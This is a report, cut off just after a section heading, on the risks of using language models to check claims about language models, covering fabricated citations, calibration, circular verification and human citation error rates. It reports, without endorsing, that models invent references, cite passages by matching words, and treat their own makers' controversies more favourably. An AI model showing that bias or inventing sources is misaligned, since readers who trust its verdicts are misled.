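# Risks of using language models to fact-check claims about language models

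## What checking a claim about a language model involves

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to write, program and check facts. To check a fact, a reader pastes in a statement and asks whether it is true, or asks for a source. Often the statement is about language models themselves, such as a claim about how well they do on a medical exam or how many companies use them.

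Researchers who automate fact-checking usually divide it into picking out claims, retrieving evidence and reaching a verdict, as Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* For a claim that leans on a citation, a finer division is more useful:

1. State the claim exactly.
2. Find its source.
3. Confirm that the source exists.
4. Confirm that the source supports the claim.
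5. Judge whether the source is reliable and independent.

A language model can attempt all five, but each is harder than usual when the claim is about language models. The evidence is recent, and much of it appears outside journals, in preprints (papers posted online before peer review), system cards (documents in which a company describes a new model and its safety tests) and company blog posts. Companies replace and rename their models within months. The model doing the checking may also be the subject of the claim, or come from the same company as the model that is.

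### Stating the claim exactly

In an invented example, the claim "AI gets one tax question in three wrong" is based on "Tax Questions as a Test of Language Models", a preprint that two researchers, Brandt and Osei, posted in February 2026. They asked a model named Corvid 2, without web search, 300 questions about Danish income tax, and it got 100 wrong. An exact version of the claim would name the model, the date, the settings and the questions. Without these details, it is unclear what evidence would count for or against the claim.

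Published work often omits which model was tested, when, and with what settings. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, gives the example of a finding that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 68% when queried in September 2024. That finding stays true after newer models appear, but the next release may make it false if it is reworded as "large language models achieve 68%". Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined thousands of papers that test language models. They found that many tested models that newer ones had already surpassed, left out the date or the settings, and then drew conclusions about "AI". They add that a result isn't wrong just because it is old. It may well hold for newer models, but somebody has to test that.

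Even an exact product name may not identify the model that produced an answer. Iacono cites Anthropic's statement that it could route some requests for Claude Fable 5 to a different model, Opus 4.8, when they triggered a safeguard.

At this step a language model can split a passage into separate claims, write each as a full sentence and list what is missing. The danger is that it also fills in the missing details itself. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025), which presents a claim-extraction tool called Claimify, criticises an earlier method for making the model resolve every ambiguity from memory. For example, a checker that assumes, without saying so, that "AI" means ChatGPT has changed the tax claim before looking for any evidence.

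### Finding a source

A model can look for a source by searching or by answering from memory, which means using only what it learned in training.

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model gives high probability to text like its training data. The model then writes a reference from memory by producing one small piece after another, each likely given the pieces before it, rather than by looking up a stored record. It might start with a surname that fits the topic, then add a second surname, a year, a title and a journal. References follow rigid formats, so the model gets the format right, but the pieces may not belong together.

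Niimi (2025) reports in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT-4.1, when asked for papers on a marketing technique called RFM analysis, returned a 2010 journal article that does not exist. Niimi traced some of its author names, the start of its title and its journal name to different real publications. In a set of 100 computer science references from the same model, accuracy rose with the real paper's citation count, and above roughly 1,200 citations the model reproduced the bibliographic record almost word for word. The model got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than journal names and page numbers. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, graded the whole author list as a single item and found that it was wrong more often than any other part of the reference. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that when researchers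 repeat a request, real papers that the model remembers well tend to recur, while invented ones vary.

An invented reference can look just like a real one. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) describes ones that attach real authors to fictitious titles in faultless format. The ten models in Naser's test produced no formal references unless the question asked for them, so asking for a source is what triggers the invention. Chen and colleagues could often detect a wrong detail in a reference from the internal activity of one open model, but the model printed that reference with the same apparent confidence as a correct one.

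*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a general explanation of why a model does not admit that it has no source. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. "Hallucination" is the field's word for a plausible falsehood. Their argument covers the two stages of training in turn.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to match the distribution of its training text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid statements with an easier task, which is to look at a statement and decide whether it is valid. Any language model can do the easier task after a fashion, if one reads a high probability as "valid" and a low one as "error". They prove that

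error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in deciding) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. The ratio is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated, and pretraining tends to keep it small. So where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, a well-calibrated model will write false ones, even if its training text contained no errors at all.

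"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays as its main example of facts that follow no pattern, since a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The details of a little-cited paper seem to be facts of the same kind. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title.

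A model can avoid such errors by answering "I don't know", and the second stage of training could teach it to. But developers compare models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday then scores 1/365 of a point on average, while abstaining scores zero. Training for high scores therefore favours guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

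The two main claims in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" differ in how well they are supported. The claim about pretraining rests on a proof about a simplified model of training. The claim that benchmark scoring encourages guessing rests on an argument from incentives, supported by a survey of ten popular benchmarks, nine of which mark answers simply right or wrong. This second claim seems plausible, but it is not known how much of the guessing in today's products comes from benchmark scoring.

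A model's memory also ends at its training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing. The cutoff is rarely sharp. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, note that Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Sonnet 4.6, August 2025 for the period it knows reliably and January 2026 for the training data as a whole. If a model's training data end before February 2026, they contain nothing about Brandt and Osei's preprint, and from memory the model can only decline to answer or make up an answer. Claims about the newest models postdate the cutoff almost by definition.

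Search helps with that. The program sends queries to a search engine and adds the text it gets back to the model's input before the model writes its answer. The model still writes piece by piece, however, and *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model connected to a database may corrupt bibliographic details while handling the results.

A model can still rely on memory when search is switched on. Rao and Callison-Burch asked three models with search, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for the bibliographic details of 931 papers. The models did much better on famous papers than on new ones. If search fully made up for gaps in memory, this should not happen. Part of the difference may come from search engines indexing new papers late, since accuracy on the AI papers fell from 2025 to 2026 even for GPT-5, whose training cutoff came before both years.

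### Confirming that the source exists

Checking a claim against its source requires a reference precise enough to look up. The sentence "Researchers recently found that AI gets one tax question in three wrong" gives no author, title or date. This is an unverifiable attribution, meaning a mention of a source too vague for a reader to find it or check the claim against it. The sentence may well be based on Brandt and Osei's preprint, but a reader cannot know that.

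Now suppose that a chatbot supports the tax claim with "Brandt and Keller, 'Why Chatbots Misread the Tax Code', 2025". In this example, Brandt is a researcher in the field, but the paper does not exist, so the reference is fabricated. If the chatbot instead cites Brandt and Osei's preprint but adds a third author and gives the title as "Tax Law as a Benchmark for Chatbots", the reference is corrupted, meaning that the work is real but the details are wrong. With some effort, a reader can correct a corrupted reference by finding the real work, which is impossible with a fabricated one.

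Some references can be hard to classify as either fabricated or corrupted. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) describes "chimeric" references, which combine parts of real publications into a description of one that does not exist. A few give a real paper's correct identifier but invented authors and an altered title. Because the link works, a checker that tests only the link accepts the reference. İlter counts these references as fabricated, though one could also call them corrupted references to the real papers.

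A model with access to scholarly databases can do much of the work of checking a citation, which is mostly looking up a title and comparing names. Without that access, a model asked whether a paper exists can only rely on its memory, which may have produced the false citation in the first place. A failed search does not prove that a work doesn't exist, because scholarly indexes often omit blog posts and model cards (the short descriptions that developers publish with their models), where much of the evidence about language models appears. For this reason, İlter's audit kept "not found" separate from "not checked".

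### Confirming that the source supports the claim

An unsupported citation is a reference to a real, findable source that does not support the claim it is cited for. For example, someone might cite Brandt and Osei for the statement that "AI gets one tax question in three wrong". Even if every detail of the reference is correct, the citation is unsupported because the preprint covers only one model, one country's income tax and one setting.

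*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts such errors into nine kinds. The tax citation is an over-generalisation, which presents a specific finding as a broad one. In a partial-evidence error, the source supports only part of the sentence, as it would if the writer added that accountants do better. In a no-evidence error, the source supports none of it. Liu and colleagues gave eight language models pairs of citing sentences and source passages, and the models had the most trouble with errors like these, which involve meaning rather than a changed number or name. People created most of the errors in the test by deliberately distorting correct citations, so authors' natural mistakes may be easier or harder to spot.

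A model can also give the wrong verdict when it has the right passage. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a model checking the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to US prosperity. The model had the sentence that refuted the claim and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was false, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. An automatic rule caught the mismatch but replaced the verdict with "not enough information", which was also wrong.

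A link cited in a model's answer may also have had no part in producing that answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a small open model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited the passage about Ledger. When they copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary. It had apparently chosen the citation by matching words rather than meaning. Larger models may do this less often, but a correct answer beside a working link is weak evidence that the linked page supports it.

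The result of a citation check depends on what it measures. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tests separately whether a link opens, whether the page is on topic and whether the page supports the claim. In its tests, when AI research tools searched more deeply, their factual accuracy fell, but their links opened and led to relevant pages about as often as before.

### Judging reliability and independence

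Even if the preprint exists and supports the exact version of the claim, a checker has to assess how good the evidence is, including who ran the test, whether the questions were fair, and whether the company that sells Corvid 2 paid for it. A model can collect much of this information, but weighing it takes judgement, and a new preprint may not have been replicated yet.

Repetition is easy to mistake for independent agreement. If five news sites report Brandt and Osei's result, there has still been only one test. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) therefore counts separate acts of gathering evidence, such as different experiments or interviews, rather than outlets. Some models do not make this distinction. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed four models false claims about invented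 people. Phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after a single news report and 90% after three identical copies from different outlets. Adding a note that all three were reprints of one story made no significant difference to phi4's answers, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims when given the same note.

The worst case is circular verification, in which the evidence or the checker is not independent of the output being checked. The evidence is not independent if a chatbot invents the Brandt and Keller paper, a website repeats the reference, and a second chatbot finds the website and reports the paper as confirmed. Asking the first chatbot whether its reference is real is also circular, because the checker produced the reference. A second model may not be independent either. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out that two models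 can agree because they learned from the same data or because one was derived from the other.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that one model's judgement of another model's output is inherently circular, however good the models become. That seems right when both models answer from memory, but too strong when a model retrieves the source preprint and shows the passage to a reader, who can then check it without trusting either model.

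A model checking claims about AI companies may also be biased for or against some of them. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own maker's controversies more favourably than those of other companies. There was no such evidence for models from Alibaba, Meta or Google. *Value Leakage* (2026) mentioned a possible investment in one AI company or another, then asked models how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst. Claude models leaned towards Anthropic, GPT models were neutral about OpenAI and Gemini leaned slightly against Google. The two results disagree about OpenAI, perhaps because the tasks differ. Both studies concern tone and forecasts, not whether models get facts about their makers wrong. Still, it seems safer to check a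 claim about a company's model with a model from another company.

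## How often models invent references, and how often people misquote them

How often a language model invents a reference depends on the model, the subject and the wording of the request. Naser varied all three in an audit of ten commercial models and 69,557 references, and found fabrication rates from 11.4% to 56.8%. Human authors also cite badly, as people often point out in response to figures like these, and medical researchers have been measuring how badly since the 1980s. But the audits of models and the studies of people count different things, so comparing their percentages requires working out what each is a percentage of.

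### Naser's audit of ten models

The audit covered 101 topics in four fields: structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine, and AI and language processing. The models had no search tool, and the main task was to recall papers from memory. One version of the question asked for the most important and influential papers on a topic, and the other asked for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025. Naser put each question to each model three times. The instructions were to cite only papers the model was confident existed and to list at least eight, so a model that could recall only five had to break one of the two rules.

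Naser also had the model pick the five most relevant papers from a list of real ones. As a control, the model explained the topic without giving references.

A program then searched for each reference in CrossRef, which registers permanent identifiers for publications, and in OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two large indexes of research papers. It scored the closest match from 0 to 100. The title counted for 60% of the score, and the authors and year for 20% each. Naser counted a reference as real if it scored at least 80, and otherwise as fabricated. The table shows the share of each model's references that scored below 80, and the share that scored below 65.

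| Model | Company | Failed at 80 | Failed at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | OpenAI | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | OpenAI | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | Mistral | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic | 48.8% | 19.2% |
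| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Of the four fields, AI and language processing had the lowest rate, at 26.6%. Biomedicine came next (39.4%), then climate and environmental science (41.8%) and structural engineering (50.1%). Naser attributes the differences to the training data, which contain more of the literature in some fields than in others. AI research is widely available on the open web in preprints, blogs and conference proceedings, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals.

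The fabrication rate was also higher when models were asked for recent work (74.1%) than for influential work (55.0%), and this was true of every model. The low rate for AI was measured on topics with famous papers, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, whereas claims about new models rest on recent papers. Naser gives no separate rate for recent AI papers, but *GhostCite* breaks down the results of a similar test by date. In that test, 13 models were asked for references in 40 branches of computer science. Of the references that the models dated to 2000, 28% were false, compared with 99% of those dated to 2025. Most of the 13 models came out during 2025, so their training data can have included little of that year's work.

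### What counts as fabricated

Naser's count of "fabricated" references includes some to real works. Of the references that failed, 58% scored between 65 and 79. To test the scoring, Naser had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search the web for a sample of 75 references in this band, and it found 71 of them to be real. So most references in the band are to real works, but either they contain errors or the program matched them badly. Lowering the pass mark to 65 reduces the overall fabrication rate from 42% to 17%.

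Probably close to 17% of the references in the whole audit pointed to nothing. GPT-4.1-mini searched for 75 of the references that Naser's program had classed as fabricated and found only eight real ones, though it is a little awkward that this evidence comes from a language model. The share would be lower if models mostly distort real papers rather than invent new ones, which Naser infers because only 6% of the failed references bore no detectable resemblance to any indexed work. That may be true of many of them, but resemblance is weak evidence, because a title that strings together the usual words of a field will look like some real title by chance.

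17% is probably too low an estimate for someone who asks a model to recall sources. At the stricter pass mark, the overall rate of 42% is lower than the rates for both recent work (74.1%) and influential work (55.0%). Unless one of these figures is wrong, the overall rate must also include an easier task, presumably the one in which models chose from a list of real papers. Naser does not report a separate rate for the recall questions at a pass mark of 65.

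The same mixing may understate the rate for GPT-5-mini, which had the lowest of any model. It gave 3,555 references, about three per answer, although one task asked for five and the other for at least eight. Most of the other models gave at least twice as many. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained its GPT-5 models to cite only when they are confident, which would be a real improvement. But if GPT-5-mini left out references mostly on the recall questions, a larger share of the ones it gave came from the lists, where errors were very unlikely.

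Naser's conclusion that models invent references only when people ask for them is also shaky. It rests on the control, whose instructions told the models not to cite specific papers, authors or references. None did, but the control didn't test what models do when a prompt doesn't mention references, as people's questions to chatbots usually don't.

### Agreement, repetition and a classifier

Naser looked for easy ways to separate real references from invented ones, and found that agreement between models was a strong signal. When only one of the ten models gave a title, it matched a real paper 16.5% of the time. This rose to 87.4% when two models gave the same title, and 95.6% when three or more did. Asking one model the same question three times worked nearly as well. References that appeared in only one run were real 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for those that appeared in at least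 two.

Invented references tend to vary from one answer to the next, so a reference that appears in several answers is more likely to be real. However, the figures may overstate this effect. If they include the answers in which models chose from the same list of real papers, some of the agreement was bound to be on real papers.

A bigger problem for checking claims about AI is that requiring agreement between models is likely to filter out real papers that are new. The real papers that the models recalled were well known, with a median of about 360 to 1,130 citations depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields. A preprint from last month has hardly any citations, so several models are unlikely to recall it.

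Naser also trained a classifier to tell real references from fabricated ones using only their text. It uses 27 features, such as title length and number of authors. Fabricated references tended to have fewer authors (1.8 on average, against 2.1) and rarely contained "et al." (5% against 22%). Given one real and one fabricated reference, the classifier rated the fabricated one as more suspicious about 88% of the time. For models whose references were not in its training data, the average was 83%, ranging from 67% for Kimi K2.5 to 92% for GPT-4o-mini. It classified 79% of references correctly, while labeling every reference real would have been correct for 58%.

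These results depend on the stricter pass mark, so the classifier learned to call many corrupted references fabricated. It may also have learned something about the matching program. The author list counted for a fifth of the matching score, so a reference with missing authors may have scored badly for that reason alone. Naser proposes using the classifier to decide which references to look up first. That seems sensible, since looking up a reference is quick and gives much better evidence than judging its style.

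### How the tested models compare with current ones

Naser chose small and mid-sized models, leaving out specialised reasoning models and the largest systems of the time, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus. By November 2026, Liu and colleagues were testing GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on citation errors. So the models in the table above are older and mostly cheaper than the ones many people now use, and they were tested without search. Search reduces invention, but in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), systems with web access still fabricated 3–13% of the web addresses they cited.

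Some of Naser's comparisons suggest that a current model would do better from memory. GPT-5-mini did better than the older GPT-4o-mini, and within the same generation, Llama 4 Maverick did better than the smaller Llama 4 Scout. But Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Claude Haiku 3.5 at both pass marks, so a newer model isn't always better.

Size is not a safe guide across studies either. In the *GhostCite* test, which compared titles only, fabrication rates ranged from 14% for a DeepSeek model to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 22%, GPT-5 at 51% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 59%. The smaller GPT-5-mini had a rate of 11% in Naser's audit. Different tasks probably explain most of the gap between it and GPT-5, since the *GhostCite* prompts required 10, 20 or 30 references at a time and offered no list to choose from. A fabrication rate therefore describes a model doing a particular task,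 and it can change a great deal when the task changes.

The earliest audits are now mainly of historical interest because hardly anyone still uses the models they tested, though people still quote the results as facts about "AI". As Naser recounts, Walters and Wilder checked 636 references in 2023 and found that GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. A year later, Chelli and colleagues reported rates of 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Google's Bard on medical topics.

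### Quotation errors in medicine

Researchers who study citations in medical publishing use "quotation" for any statement an author attributes to a source, whether or not it repeats the source's words. A quotation error is a statement that misrepresents the source. Finding one takes much more work than finding a fabricated reference, because someone has to get the cited work, read it and compare it with the statement.

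Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations or references against their sources. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors, in which the source does not support the claim at all, occur in 8.0% of quotations. In one example, an article made a strong claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. Minor errors, such as writing "42 patients" when the source describes 42 abscesses in 40 patients, are about as common.

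The rate of misquotation has stayed flat for about forty years. The articles studied date from 1984 to 2022, so nearly all predate ChatGPT, and Baethge and Jergas remark that theirs may be one of the last estimates largely unaffected by AI. The rate varies a lot between studies. Baethge and Jergas calculate that a similar new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. Articles in more prestigious journals contained slightly fewer errors, but the link was weak.

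Judging whether a quotation is wrong is partly subjective. Seven of the 46 studies reported how well their raters agreed. Their average kappa was 0.73, which is good, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Raters may agree less about minor errors, though. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) mentions one study that reported kappa for minor errors separately, which was only 0.26. The figures for major errors are therefore more reliable.

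### How the denominator changes the rate

The 2015 review, by the same two researchers, reported a much higher total error rate, with 25.4% of quotations wrong and 11.9% seriously wrong. Most of the difference comes from how the rates were calculated, so it isn't good evidence that authors have become more careful.

An article often cites the same reference for several statements, so the error rate depends on whether researchers divide the number of errors by the number of references or by the number of statements. Many of the 15 studies reviewed in Mogull (2017), *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, divided by references. Together, the 15 studies found 804 errors for 3,337 references, or 24.1 errors per 100 references. The studies that reported both numbers had 1.66 statements per reference, and Mogull used this ratio to estimate that the 3,337 references supported 5,535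 statements. That gives 14.5 errors per 100 statements.

Baethge and Jergas made a similar correction in 2025, using 1.56 quotations per reference for the 22 studies that had not counted quotations. When they applied it to the 28 studies from their 2015 review, the total fell from 25.4% to 17.0%, almost exactly the new figure.

| Review | Studies | Errors divided by | All errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
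| 2015 | 28 | mostly references | 25.4% | 11.9% |
| 2017 | 15 | quotations, partly estimated | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| 2025 | 46 | quotations, partly estimated | 16.9% | 8.0% |

The three totals also differ in how they treat secondary citations, in which an author cites a review article for a finding that the review took from somewhere else. The 2015 and 2025 totals include these as errors where the original studies did, while Mogull removed them wherever the data allowed.

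Dividing errors by the number of quotations gives an accurate rate only if the raters checked every quotation and recorded every error. In several studies they did not. Some recorded only the worst error for each reference, and at least one checked only the first place where the article cited it. Dividing their errors by an estimate of all the quotations counts quotations with unrecorded errors as correct. The 14.5% therefore seems more likely to be too low than too high, although Mogull thinks that recording only the worst error makes it slightly too high. The 2025 data are consistent with an underestimate, since the total error rate was 12.7% in the studies with an estimated denominator and 21.5% in the others. Baethge and Jergas also believe that their figure is more likely an underestimate than an overestimate.

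On any of these counts, about one quotation in ten is seriously wrong, give or take a few percentage points.

### Copied misprints

Citing a paper without having opened it is one way to misrepresent it. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury tried to estimate how common this is from misprints in citations of a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. Of about 4,300 citations, 196 contained a misprint, such as a wrong page number, but there were only 45 different misprints. One wrong page number appeared 78 times.

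Two people probably rarely make the same typing error independently, so Simkin and Roychowdhury infer that most of the repeats come from authors who copied the reference from somebody else's reference list. At least 151 of the 196 must have copied. If the other 45 all consulted the original, 23% (45/196) did.

Citations with misprints are not a fair sample of all citations, however, because copying is how most of them come about. To allow for this, the two researchers built a simple model of citing. Each new author finds the reference in a randomly chosen earlier paper. With probability R the author consults the original, and otherwise copies the reference as it stands. Either way, the author makes a new misprint with probability M. If t is the share of all citations that contain a misprint, then t settles at the level where

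t = M + (1 − R)(1 − M)t

The first term stands for new misprints, and the second for citers who copy a citation that already has a misprint and add no new one. There were 45 different misprints in 4,300 citations, so M is about 0.010, and t is 196/4,300, or about 0.046. Solving for R, the share of citers who read the original, gives 0.22. A version of the model in which t is still rising gives 0.17. These estimates led to the paper's well-known conclusion that only about 20% of citers read the original.

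The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Simkin and Roychowdhury define a "reader" as someone who took the reference from a trustworthy source, which could be the paper itself or a well-used database. That person may not have read the paper. An author can also read a paper carefully and still copy the reference from somewhere else. This is surely not rare now, but Simkin and Roychowdhury argue that it was rare before the internet, because copying a reference from a list took as much effort as copying it from the paper.

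The paper also underestimates the chance of repeating someone else's misprint by coincidence. It puts that chance at one in 10,000 for a four-digit page number with one wrong digit, but a four-digit number has only 36 variants that differ by exactly one digit. Some of the repeats may therefore be accidental, though coincidence still can't easily explain why the same wrong number appeared 78 times.

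In later work, Simkin and Roychowdhury made a more careful claim. In *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, they estimate how many citations authors copied, and acknowledge the debate over whether copying means not reading. In *Theory of citing* (2011), they report that the great majority of misprints in citations to twelve high-profile papers repeat earlier ones. Only famous papers collect enough misprints to study, but authors may be more willing to cite a classic unread than an obscure paper.

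Identical errors can also come from a shared source of reference records. *GhostCite* found 16 conference papers that cited AugMix, a 2020 paper on image recognition, under the same wrong title. It traced the error to OpenReview, a website that many AI conferences use to manage submissions, where the button for exporting a reference returned the wrong title. An author who had read all of AugMix could still cite it incorrectly by using that button. In the *GhostCite* survey, 39 of 94 researchers admitted to pasting ready-made reference records without checking them.

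Copied misprints are therefore good evidence that authors accept references without checking them. They are weaker evidence that authors haven't read the papers, so the 20% figure should not be used to estimate how many scientists read what they cite.

### Whether people and models make the same errors

With a pass mark of 65, 17% of the references in Naser's audit failed. Baethge and Jergas found errors in 16.9% of quotations. The similarity is a coincidence and doesn't show that models cite about as well as people do.

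Naser measured whether the papers that models listed on a topic existed, but not whether they supported any particular statement. The medical studies measured whether real sources supported particular statements, and left out invented references. Jergas and Baethge, for example, removed references from their count when the original researchers could not track down the source.

A fair comparison of people and models treats each kind of error separately. People cite nonexistent works far less often than models working from memory do. *GhostCite* found that fewer than 1% of papers at eight AI and security conferences between 2020 and 2024 contained at least one reference that was untraceable or had a badly wrong title. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) searched 113,588 references in computing education papers published since 2021. They found 30 with demonstrably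 made-up details, all in papers from 2025 and 2026. Their cautious method will have missed some, but it was just as cautious for the earlier papers, where they found none.

People do get details wrong. *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review* reports that about a third of one percent of citations contain obvious errors, such as a page number beyond the end of the volume, and that less obvious errors are probably much more common. People and models also tend to make different errors. A person might well leave out one author by mistake, but is unlikely to replace them all. In the references that Denny and colleagues examined by hand, the most common author error was an omitted name. Of the 30 made-up references, 17 paired a real title with at least some false author names, often those of well-known researchers in the field who had nothing to do with the paper.

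There is a good estimate of how often people misrepresent the sources they cite, at least in medicine. For models, the relevant evidence comes from audits of search-based answers, which check whether a linked page supports a sentence but use different criteria for what counts as an error.

Another difference is that the medical studies looked at published articles, which co-authors, reviewers and editors had had a chance to correct, while the audits looked at a model's first answer. The rate of quotation errors in researchers' first drafts is unknown and could be much higher than 17%.

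### Testing the argument that people err as well

A checker who finds a claim in a peer-reviewed article, with a real reference behind it, still has to check that the source supports the claim. If the medical figures are any guide, there is roughly a one in ten chance that it does not. In one way these errors are worse than invented references. A database search will expose most invented references within a minute or two, but a quotation error can go unnoticed for decades because finding it takes an expert with time to read the source.

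The human error rate is not a reason to trust references from a model. It would be reassuring if model errors replaced a similar number of human errors, but a person usually takes the references from the model and then writes, or at least approves, the sentences that cite them, so the errors add up. Suppose that 17% of a model's references do not exist, and that the author seriously misrepresents 8% of the rest. Then about 24% of the citations are worthless. An author who looks up every reference can remove nearly all of the invented ones, but this does nothing about the misrepresented ones.

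The argument also omits that readers can check a misquotation against the real paper, but have no paper to check when the reference is fabricated.

A stronger version of the argument would compare whole methods of checking. A person with a current model and a search engine might well verify claims more accurately than a person working alone for the same length of time. To test this, researchers would have to give both groups the same claims and databases, then score whether the sources exist and whether they support the claims. None of the audits or reviews discussed here did that, so they can't settle the question.

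### The missing baseline for AI research

All the large studies of quotation errors come from medicine. No one seems to have measured what share of statements in AI papers misrepresent their sources, which would be the useful figure for a report on claims about language models.

Liu and colleagues come closest to the subject. Their dataset of 1,453 citations comes largely from AI research, and about 65% of the citations are wrong. But most of those errors were introduced deliberately, so the share doesn't measure how often authors make such mistakes. Liu and colleagues also searched published papers for natural examples and found at least one for every specific type of error in their scheme. They cited the 2015 medical review for a figure on how common such errors are.

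There is little other evidence. *OARelatedWork* (2024), a dataset of the sections in which papers discuss earlier research, includes a check of 121 statements written by people. The researchers could not verify 23 of them, 13 because of a missing citation or a fault in the researchers' own text processing. The other ten, or 8% of the 121, made claims that the sources did not support. This is close to the medical rate for major errors, but with only ten cases the similarity may be chance. In computing education, a neighbouring field, Denny and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Simon and others, who found that authors citing research on pass rates did not always represent its conclusions accurately.

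Such figures can easily be wrong, even when they measure a simpler problem in AI papers. İlter first reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no identifiable work. After a reader asked how this figure fitted with the breakdown in İlter's paper, İlter checked the survey authors' source files and withdrew it. The program had read the references from PDF files, where a lost space can break an identifier and a fragment of a table can look like a reference.

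It isn't clear whether the medical rate would be too high or too low for AI. AI researchers write quickly and cite many preprints, which their authors may later revise, but most of the papers they cite are free to read and therefore easier to check. Even within medicine, Mogull's recalculated rates range from 4% in a study of psychiatry journals to 34% in a study of orthopaedic journals, and a second orthopaedic study, which included some of the same journals, found 18%. Rates vary so much within medicine that their average is a poor guide to another discipline. A usable baseline would need a random sample of statements from AI papers, and two people who know the field to read each cited source independently.

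## Two court declarations about AI with citations corrupted by AI

Audits count false references but rarely show how they get into finished documents. Court cases sometimes do, because lawyers and witnesses may have to explain their mistakes to a judge. In two recent US cases, experts submitted declarations (written statements signed under penalty of perjury) about AI in which a language model had introduced errors into the citations. In *Concord Music v. Anthropic*, Claude gave the wrong title and authors for a real article. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, GPT-4o cited two articles that do not exist.

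### A sample of Claude's outputs

Universal Music Group, Concord and ABKCO are suing Anthropic over its use of song lyrics to train Claude, as Fortune (2025) reported. The publishers wanted to know how often people ask Claude for lyrics. The court told Anthropic to hand over a representative sample from hundreds of millions of prompts and answers, and the two sides then disagreed about the size of the sample. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, argued for 1 million records in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal*, filed on 30 April 2025.

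Chen used a standard formula for the number of records needed:

n = Z²(1 − p) / (E²p)

Here p is the expected share of records in which someone asks for lyrics, E is the relative margin of error, and Z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. If the true share is 0.01%, a relative margin of 25% means the estimate should usually fall between 0.0075% and 0.0125%. Chen calculated that this would take 614,595 records. Halving the margin quadruples the sample, so the margin largely determined how many records Anthropic would have to hand over.

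In paragraph 9, Chen wrote that statisticians widely accept a 25% margin for extremely rare events and that peer-reviewed research extensively supports it. A footnote listed three sources. The first was "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data", by Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel, in a 2024 issue of *The American Statistician*. That article does not exist, and the link in the citation led to a different article in the same journal, "Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events", by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke.

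### How formatting corrupted the reference

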